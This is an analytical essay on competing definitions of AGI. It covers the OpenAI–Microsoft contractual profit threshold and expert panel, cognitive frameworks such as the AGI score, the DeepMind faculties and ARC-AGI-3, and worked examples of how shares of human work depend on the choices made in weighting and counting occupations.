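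Wind speed is an imperfect guide to damage. A storm can wreck a city while the instrument a few miles away records a moderate wind, and the insurer then gets nothing. Companies accept this because a slightly inaccurate settlement on a known date can cost less than years in court. A trigger for AGI could likewise be useful to both companies even if it describes intelligence badly.

### The profit threshold

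The 2023 agreement apparently added such a trigger. In December 2024 The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors were entitled to. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

The figure came from the caps on investors' returns, and the companies could agree to it without believing that it measured intelligence. Microsoft had put in billions of dollars and could lose its rights if OpenAI declared AGI. The threshold protected Microsoft by delaying that declaration until the technology could earn enough to pay investors everything OpenAI had promised them. OpenAI got the largest investment in its history and kept a way to recover its technology.

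According to testimony at the trial, Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). David Schizer, a law professor testifying for Musk, said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to repay all its investors, according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. The most likely reason this is so much more than the contract's $100 billion threshold is that the threshold covered only the earliest investors, and Microsoft's $92 billion would account for most of their share.

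Microsoft's target was also due to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Four 20 percent increases would have raised it from $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold followed the investors' entitlements, as the reported wording suggests, it would have risen every year regardless of what AI systems could do.

Reports of the clause often blurred the difference between being able to generate the profits and having generated them. The Decoder, for example, wrote that the systems "need to generate" the returns. A requirement to have earned the money would have been easy to check, and OpenAI was far from meeting it. At the end of 2024 it was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Quartz (2026) reported a Microsoft executive's testimony that the company's total revenue from the relationship had reached only about $9.5 billion, and revenue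 is larger than profit.

The wording that The Information published required only the ability to earn the profits. A company can own a system that could earn enormous sums and still lose money because it is spending heavily on new data centers, so OpenAI might have used a forecast to claim that it had met the threshold. Microsoft could have responded with a lower forecast. This wording fits the idea of AGI as a capability better, but it lacks most of the certainty that makes a number attractive in a contract.

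### Profit as a sign of intelligence

Marcus ridiculed the profit definition by pointing out that Apple's iPhones would have achieved AGI long ago. The example works against any definition based on profit alone, since a product can earn $100 billion without being intelligent. It works less well against the reported contract. The Information's phrase "only when" makes the profits necessary for AGI but not sufficient, and The Decoder described them as an addition to wording like the charter's. An iPhone would have failed that other part of the test because it does not outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

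Profit can also understate a machine's intelligence. Suppose two companies each built a machine that could do any job better than any person. If they competed hard on price, customers would get nearly all the benefit, and perhaps neither company would ever earn $100 billion. Under the reported clause, OpenAI's machine might then not have counted as AGI, because a rival had built an equally good one. Profit depends on competition, costs and patents as well as on what a machine can do. The charter definition is vague, but it at least refers to the machine's performance.

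### The expert panel

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure so that it could raise more money, and the two companies spent much of 2025 negotiating. According to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would declare AGI too early based on one impressive model.

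Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on October 28, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Much less now depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology.

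Accounts differ on when Microsoft first gained rights to technology beyond AGI. Luciano-Adams reported that Musk's lawyer placed them in the 2023 agreement. Piedmont Exedra (2026), which also covered Nadella's testimony, reported that the 2025 restructuring added them. OpenAI's announcement supports the later date because it lists the rights among the terms that changed.

OpenAI still had a strong financial reason to want the panel to verify AGI. It was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, Reuters reported, and those payments would essentially end once the panel did so. Microsoft therefore had a financial reason to want the panel to take its time. In exchange for its concessions, OpenAI got the restructuring and the investment that depended on it. Microsoft got a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and uncapped returns.

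The new arrangement addressed who would decide, but not how. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had not published a definition, criteria or the names of the panel's members. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, Altman and Nadella made it clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition or a timeline.

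A contract can reasonably rely on expert judgment. Drug approval, for example, depends on it, and companies write drug approval into contracts because the regulator already exists, publishes its standards, and is independent of both parties. As far as is publicly known, the AGI panel had none of these advantages. Its members would have had to choose between the charter's wording, a profit forecast, and their own idea of intelligence, and billions of dollars would have depended on their choice.

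### How the clause ended

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for deciding whether AGI has arrived. The companies still did not publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the profit threshold had survived the October agreement.

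Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making new deals that ended when AGI arrived, because AGI was a "near-term thing". The clause had been easy to agree to in 2019 because AGI seemed remote. Once both sides could imagine AGI being declared before the contract ended, each had a great deal to lose from a dispute over what the term meant.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the incentive to argue about AGI. Under terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concluded that this had ended the AGI clause, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, agreed. The announcement did not mention confidential research methods, so AGI may still have affected Microsoft's access to them.

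Microsoft would keep receiving payments from OpenAI even if AGI was declared, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's payments were capped, at $38 billion according to The Information, as cited by GeekWire. OpenAI could also sell all its products through other cloud companies, since Microsoft's license was no longer exclusive.

The trial that made the 2019 contract public did not test its definition of AGI either. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that the case was about broken promises rather than technology, and she barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The Information described AGI as ever-present in the courtroom but hardly discussed directly. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, the share of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

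## The case for defining AGI by mental abilities

The main argument for a cognitive definition is that mental abilities carry over from one task to another. A record of the jobs a machine has done is little help in predicting how well it will do others. Someone who knows that it reasons well but cannot retain what it learns can predict more without trying it in a job first. It will probably answer an isolated tax question correctly, but it will make a poor assistant because it will need the same briefing every morning. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) draw roughly this distinction between the two kinds of test. They want to use cognitive tests to explain why a system fails, and tests on real work to guide deployment decisions and predict economic effects.

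A cognitive score also stays the same when wages change, unlike the result of a test that weights work by pay.

The argument from prediction assumes that the abilities a test measures carry over to practical tasks. Psychologists have a great deal of evidence that they do in people. Burnell and colleagues think the same is likely in machines, but acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate it. They expect, for example, that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long assignments.

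### Levels instead of a finish line

The *Levels of AGI* paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), also at Google DeepMind, replaced a single threshold with a grid. The grid classifies systems by generality, which is either narrow or general, and by performance, which rises from no AI through five levels. An "emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" and "exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

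Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue as exceptional and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman, but classified both as narrow. They classified the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general, at the emerging level, because it was competent at short essays and simple programs but worse at most other tasks.

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A competent AGI would therefore be well ahead of the average person, who is unskilled at most things. Morris and colleagues thought the competent level came closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI.

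A system earns a level in the general column by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to specify how many tasks count as "most", a word OpenAI's charter also leaves undefined. They expected a very high percentage, though probably not 100, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others.

"Levels of AGI" compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should describe what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so a system need not be conscious or work like a brain. It should require quality as well as breadth, a response to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had treated breadth alone as enough. It should leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It should count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it. Its tests should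 resemble tasks that people value in real life, whether or not anyone pays for them. Finally, it should define stages on the way to AGI as well as the endpoint.

The charter definition did fairly well by these principles. Morris and colleagues liked that it didn't depend on how a system works, and agreed that economic value could serve as a measure. But they doubted that economic value captures all of intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. They granted that it can reflect such abilities indirectly, through books and films or a chief executive's success. They also objected that a system creates economic value only once people use it, so laws or ethical worries could keep a fully capable machine from qualifying.

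The complaint about deployment is the weaker of the two, because "outperform" can describe what a system would do if someone gave it the work. Nilsson had already defined his employment test that way.

Morris and colleagues matched the economic definition in OpenAI's charter to exceptional AGI, two levels above competent, so by their reckoning it was harder to meet than most cognitive definitions. But they put another economic test, by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, at only the competent level. It gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn the money into $1 million.

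### A score built from human intelligence tests

Morris and colleagues did not propose a test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to proposing one. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Marcus. The paper defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult.

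They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to break that down into parts. For more than a century, researchers have given people many mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. Tests whose scores move together probably draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow ones, such as recalling the gist of a story, under broad ones, such as long-term memory.

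Hendrycks and colleagues gave 10 percentage points to each of ten broad abilities and divided those points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. A system's AGI score is the sum of its points, and only 100 percent counts as AGI.

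| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

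OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this inability to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

Developers work around models' weak long-term memory by putting a whole project's history into the text the model reads each time, and they use web searches to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that the memory workaround is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An employer may not care how an assistant remembers a client's name, but would notice these problems.

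They also warn against relying on the total score. A system that scored 90 percent overall but had no long-term memory would be seriously impaired, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

The 57 percent is out of date as a measure of the best AI, because OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Anyone can grade a newer model by their method, but part of the grading requires judgment, so two graders could reach different totals.

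Hendrycks and colleagues gave the economic question a separate name, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labor economically obsolete. Replacement AI has to do physical work, which their definition of AGI does not require. They have other names for AI that could engineer a pandemic or run sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, and they point out that some of these kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. Separate names let people report that one milestone has arrived and another has not, which is hard when "AGI" means both a kind of mind and an effect on employment.

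### A comparison with a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues published a framework in March 2026 that also has ten parts, though different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

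Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a US high-school degree. They would keep the tasks private so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would audit the results. For each faculty, the testers would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats.

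Burnell and colleagues don't set a score that a system must reach to count as AGI. But they hold that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so the human median on all ten faculties seems to be the minimum. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from such a result.

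Most people would fail a test for AGI that required a median score on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on every one. The g factor implies that they are related, but even if every pair had a substantial correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would pass.

No one can apply the framework fully yet, because good tests are missing for much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle to build such tests.

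The framework also differs from the AGI score in how it treats tools. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the software around it. They admit that including tools can make a test invalid. If a system can search the web, for example, a test of its memory for historical events measures only its ability to search. As a partial remedy, they would give the human participants the same tools.

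### Minimal and full AGI

Shane Legg, who helped write both DeepMind papers, distinguishes between minimal and full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

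Legg proposes testing for AGI in two stages. The system first has to pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams with access to every detail of how it works then spend months looking for something it cannot do. If they find nothing, it passes. The second stage makes the test much harder to game, because developers cannot know in advance what the teams will try.

In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Legg as managing editor. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that its launch essay reserves the term AGI for systems with every cognitive ability that human brains have. This is closer to Legg's definition of full AGI than to his definition of minimal AGI. According to the essay, current systems still fail at some basic tasks. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature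 to declare AGI. If most people can do the tasks that these systems fail, declaring AGI would be premature under both of his definitions.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, thinks skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the learner already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the new problems differ from the old ones. By this definition, someone who reaches a given standard at chess after fifty games has shown more intelligence than someone who needs five thousand.

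The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can pick up "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games require only core knowledge, meaning basic ideas about things like objects and space that people share whatever their education.

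*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation tested 458 people to set a human baseline. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed that level. Counting actions distinguishes players who have worked out the rules from those who try everything.

In spring 2026 two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

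That score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score with it was 62.7 percent. The 99.9 percent came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

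It isn't cheating for a person to keep a train of thought from one move to the next, so the higher figure seems a fair measure of the whole system, which is what Burnell and colleagues would test. But the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not solve them that way.

With OpenAI's method, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

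The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Chollet's definition suggests another reason. The baseline counts only the experience a player gains during the game, but Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of data before its first game. The games' simplicity limits how much that training can help, but nobody knows by how much. A low action count is therefore strong evidence that Astra learns efficiently within the games, but weaker evidence of how efficiently it acquired that ability.

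### Whether cognitive definitions move

When ARC Prize released its data on human performance in April 2026, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later, an AI had outperformed the people in the dataset, but ARC Prize still said that AGI had not been achieved.

The two statements are consistent, though they look like moving the goalposts, because the foundation changed its test but kept its definition. By that definition, a machine that fails at something ordinary people can do is not an AGI. Passing a test removes only one reason to doubt that a machine is an AGI.

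ARC Prize's next test may be harder to defend in this way. The organization is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself. Very few people could do well at either, so a few hundred members of the public would no longer be a suitable baseline. The standard would shift from what people in general can learn toward what the most able people can learn.

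Marcus thinks Legg has lowered the bar. In a post on X, Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what the two had publicly discussed the year before. Legg's wording does seem easier to meet than the definition Marcus had checked with him, which required a machine to be as resourceful and reliable as a human. But the idea was not new for Legg. Morris, Legg and colleagues had already summarized his original notion of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

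Google DeepMind's published wording has become stricter. In 2023, competent AGI required median skill on most cognitive tasks, while the DeepMind Institute's 2026 definition requires all the brain's cognitive capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues, who complain that AGI has been "a constantly moving goalpost", tried to set a fixed standard by listing abilities. But they let graders use the best tests available at the time of grading, so the same list could become harder to satisfy as testers get better at finding faults.

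### Arbitrary lists and borrowed tests

Critics can fairly call the choice and weighting of abilities arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. Mathematics is a separate ability only on the first list. These choices affect the totals considerably. GPT-5 would have scored 63 percent if the test had left out long-term memory storage, and 40 percent if it had left out knowledge, literacy and mathematics, the three abilities in which GPT-5 did best. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as one of many possible configurations.

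However, a system with full marks on every ability scores 100 percent under any weighting, so the arbitrary weights affect claims such as "57 percent of the way to AGI" much more than the claim that AGI has arrived. The choice of abilities does affect when a system counts as AGI. A system that could do everything a well-educated adult can do, but only slowly, would never reach 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, while Burnell and colleagues might find nothing wrong with it. Economic tests involve similar choices about which work counts.

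It is also unclear whether tests designed for people work on machines. In people, vocabulary is a fair guide to reasoning, partly because they work out what most words mean from context. A language model has seen nearly every word many times, so its vocabulary is a much weaker guide to how it reasons. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not measure the same thing in a computer, and wanted researchers to check this before using them. GPT-5's profile supports the warning, because it combines full marks in mathematics with no ability to form new memories, which would be very unusual in an adult.

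Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring one from another. They also advise rewording questions to catch models that have trained on the originals. Neither step helps with abilities that the human tests leave out. Psychologists designed those tests to find differences between people, so the tests mostly omit tasks that every healthy adult can do. A machine could fail at one of these tasks, and Legg's months of open-ended searching would be more likely to find the failure than any list of abilities taken from psychology.

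Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", a specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be general. Morris and colleagues largely agree, and want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. One failure at something people can typically do shows that a system has not reached a given level, while successes only build confidence that it has, until the remaining failures are too odd to matter in practice.

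This is how people judge one another's competence too, and it makes a cognitive definition workable for research. That definition would not have worked for OpenAI and Microsoft, whose contract required a particular date on which AGI had arrived.

### Whether people are general

A more basic objection is that human intelligence is not general, so matching it cannot make a machine general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival and that people cannot see their own blind spots. Its four authors include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks. The paper gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history. It argues that he is good only compared with other people, since a program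 that plays far better is no longer particularly hard to create.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, had already replied to LeCun on X in December 2025. He argued that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. Hassabis considered a brain general in the sense that it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

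Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory and data to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems in a human lifetime. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. Even an ideal machine would therefore have to be better at some kinds of problem than others.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human abilities cover a small part of what is possible, and Hassabis's appeal to unlimited resources does little to answer this. But most cognitive definitions don't claim otherwise. Goertzel conceded when he adopted the name that no real system would ever be totally general, and Hendrycks and colleagues ask only for the range of a well-educated adult. Carlsen is not a universal problem-solver, but his abilities are still much broader than those of the chess program Deep Blue, since he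 can also cook, drive and learn Spanish. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that a word as strong as "general" should not describe that difference, and that aiming at human abilities distracts researchers from useful things that people cannot do. This is a good argument for another name and perhaps for another research goal, but it does not show that human breadth is impossible to measure.

The objection also gives no support to economic definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues fault the charter because paid work is only a subset of tasks, and because testing performance on all of it would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks. (Their table of definitions also credits the charter's wording to Morris and colleagues, who had quoted it in order to criticize it.)

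They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't do. They don't define "useful", but mention economic value as one option. They measure this intelligence by how fast a system learns new skills, and acknowledge that their definition is most similar to Chollet's.

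## What "80 percent of human work" measures

A threshold based on work needs a list of occupations and a weight for each, just as a cognitive test of AGI needs a list of abilities and their weights. A single percentage makes this easy to overlook. Ajeya Cotra, discussing definitions of AGI in Planned Obsolescence, complained that people interpret phrases like "virtually all" in massively different ways. People who agree on "80 percent" can also mean very different amounts of work if they list or weight occupations differently, even though the figure sounds more exact.

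Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scores definitions of AGI on whether an outsider could use them to settle a dispute. The charter definition gets only partial marks. It compares machines with human workers, but it doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, or what the work may cost. Changing the charter's "most" to "80 percent" would still leave all four unspecified.

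### One AI, five percentages

A weighted average gives the share of work that AI can do:

S = Σ(w × a) / Σw

Here a is the fraction of an occupation's work that AI can do, from 0 to 1, and w is the occupation's weight, such as the hours people work in it or the wages they earn. The symbol Σ means the sum over all occupations.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work equal hours, and that every task within a job takes the same time.

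| Group | People | Hourly wage | Part of the work AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 40 | $30 | 90% |
| Software professionals | 20 | $60 | 85% |
| Carers | 20 | $20 | 30% |
| Tradespeople | 20 | $25 | 20% |

The share of work the AI can do depends on how the work is counted. Weighted by hours, the share is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 63 percent. Weighted by wages, it is 70 percent. In an hour when everyone works, the four groups earn $1,200, $1,200, $400 and $500, for a total of $3,300, and the AI can do $2,320 worth of that work.

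| What to count | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Hours | 63% |
| Work weighted by wages | 70% |
| Jobs in which AI can do at least four-fifths of the tasks | 60% |
| Hours in the two computer-based groups | 88% |
| Jobs that AI can do entirely | 0% |

Only one of these figures passes the 80 percent threshold, and it leaves out the carers and tradespeople.

The wage figure is higher than the hours figure mainly because AI can do most of the work of the software professionals, who earn two or three times as much as anyone in the manual groups. Researchers sometimes weight by neither hours nor wages. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, combines each sector's share of GDP with each occupation's share of employment within the sector. It does not weight by total wages because wages already enter its estimate of what each piece of work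 is worth, so high-paid occupations would count twice. This method is sensible for the paper's purpose, but it gives extra weight to sectors that produce a lot with few workers.

Counting tasks instead of hours can make an even bigger difference when tasks vary in length. Suppose a receptionist has ten listed duties. Nine together take one hour a day, and the tenth, greeting visitors, takes seven. An AI that can do those nine covers 90 percent of the tasks but about 12 percent of the hours.

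Counting jobs requires a cutoff for the share of a job's tasks that AI must be able to do, and a small change in the cutoff can change the result a lot. In the example, 60 percent of jobs pass if the cutoff is 85 percent. If it is 86 percent, the software professionals' jobs no longer pass, and the total falls to 40 percent. Above 90 percent, no jobs pass.

Economists' estimates of automation risk have differed depending on whether they assessed whole occupations or individual tasks. Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations and estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used the tasks that individual workers reported doing and estimated 9 percent. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) describes lower figures as a common result of estimating risk by task. People with the same job title do different things, and many spend part of the day on something a machine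 can't do. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites similar findings by the economist David Autor, who concluded that technology usually changes the mix of tasks in an occupation without eliminating it.

AI researchers also give very different forecasts for tasks and jobs. In a large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance of being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how both forecasts could be right.

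In the example, the choice of which work to include has the largest effect. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, define AGI by "most economically useful cognitive work". If cognitive work means the two computer-based groups, the example AI rises from 63 to 88 percent with the same abilities. But some cognitive work is not computer-based, such as a carer noticing that a patient is getting worse. The result also depends on which countries are included. About a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, compared with one or two percent in the United States, so an AI that passed the threshold for American work could be far below it for human work as a whole.

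### Khosla's two-thirds

Vinod Khosla, whose forecasts are probably the source of the 80 percent figure, has used it for several of these measures. His Khosla Ventures essay refers to 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs, which comes to 64 percent. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he made a prediction about 80 percent of any job and then one about 80 percent of all jobs, apparently meaning the same thing. New India Abroad's *AI could replace 80% of work in most jobs* gives two versions of one sentence of his, with "80 percent of 80 percent of all jobs" under the headline and "80 percent of all jobs" in the article.

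In March 2026 Khosla told Fortune that AI would be capable of doing "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs". Eighty percent is not two-thirds, but he may have been shortening his older formula, 80 percent of 80 percent, which comes to 64 percent, or about two-thirds.

The 64 percent is also a minimum, because it assumes that AI does exactly four-fifths of the work in 80 percent of jobs and none in the rest. If AI did all the work in the first group and nearly four-fifths in the others, the total would be almost 96 percent. An AI can also come close to 64 percent of hours and still fall well short of Khosla's formula. The example AI can do 63 percent of hours, but it can do four-fifths of the work in only 60 percent of jobs.

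### What counts as doing the work

Whether AI can do a piece of work depends on how good the work has to be, how much it may cost, and how much help the AI may have. The example so far leaves out these conditions and treats each piece of work as something AI either can or can't do.

The standard of quality could be an average person's work, an average professional's, or an expert's. An average person is a poor standard for most jobs because, as Todd points out, employers hire people who specialize in the work. But the choice between an average professional and an expert can change the result a great deal. Suppose the example AI does 85 percent of software work as well as an average professional, but only 50 percent as well as an expert. Using the expert standard for software work alone lowers the AI's share of hours from 63 to 56 percent, and its share by wages from 70 to 58 percent.

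Some definitions set no limit on cost. In *We Won't be Missed*, an economic model of a world with AGI, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) treats a kind of work as feasible for machines if some finite amount of computing can do it. Restrepo says explicitly that this does not make automation practical or efficient. The forecasts of 2047 and 2116 came from a survey with a stricter test, in which respondents estimated when machines could do the work both better and more cheaply than people.

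A cost limit is hardest to meet where workers earn the least. Suppose a machine costs $28 for each hour of human work it replaces. It undercuts the office workers and software professionals but not the carers and tradespeople, so the score falls from 63 percent to 53. A robot that does a carer's work perfectly at $28 an hour would add nothing to the score in a country where carers earn $20.

Supervision uses up some of the time that automation saves. If a person has to spend 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of AI work, a quarter of the saving disappears and the 63 percent becomes 47. Khosla Ventures' summary of Khosla's essay predicts that people will spend the next five to ten years overseeing AI "interns" and become two or three times as productive. Workers who are two or three times as productive need a half or a third of the time for each piece of work, so on that measure the interns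 would be doing between half and two-thirds of the work. However, an AI that needs an overseer would probably not be "highly autonomous" enough to meet the charter's definition.

Checking AI's work could also become more expensive as AI improves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "verification cost disease", in which the wages of people able to check machines' work rise because they are scarce. A firm could then automate nearly all of a job and still pay more each year for the few minutes of human checking that remain.

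When all three conditions apply (an expert standard for software, a cost of $28 an hour, and 15 minutes of checking), the example AI does about 35 percent of the hours. Under other conditions, the same AI does 88 percent of computer-based work.

### Why the share moves once machines do the work

Even if everyone agreed on all these choices, the share would change once people started using the AI. According to *AGI Defined*, an article in AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, the charter definition would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70 percent of the world's work.

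Taken literally, this is wrong. A tractor needs a driver, so it is not highly autonomous, and engines did only part of the work on a farm. People still pick most strawberries by hand. But machinery did eventually take over most of the hours that farming used to require in rich countries, and nobody concluded that the tractor was a general intelligence. Farming simply became a small part of the economy. Khosla's essay gives agriculture's share of US jobs as a majority in 1900 and 4 percent in 1970. (The figure for 1900 was closer to 40 percent.)

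Togelius made a broader version of this argument when he objected that people find other work once machines take over the old. He asked readers to imagine telling someone a thousand years ago that many people would one day be management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. Nobody could have foreseen such jobs, so he found it preposterous to claim that a technology would be better than people at whatever work they invented in response to it.

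Togelius also considered the reverse case, in which a language model is sent into the distant past with a computer and a big battery. It would have little economic use there because it can't milk cows or harvest wheat. It could give advice, but such an economy can support only a few advisers. The same model would score low in one century and high in another, so Togelius concluded that the economic definition depends on a particular time and culture.

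Togelius is right about time and culture, but his claim about new work is less secure. People moved into new jobs after each earlier invention because they could learn and the machines could not. An AI that learned new work as quickly as a person would remove that advantage, and Khosla gives a similar reason for thinking that this time could be different. Togelius's argument works well against a machine that has mastered a list of today's jobs, but much less well against one that can learn new jobs.

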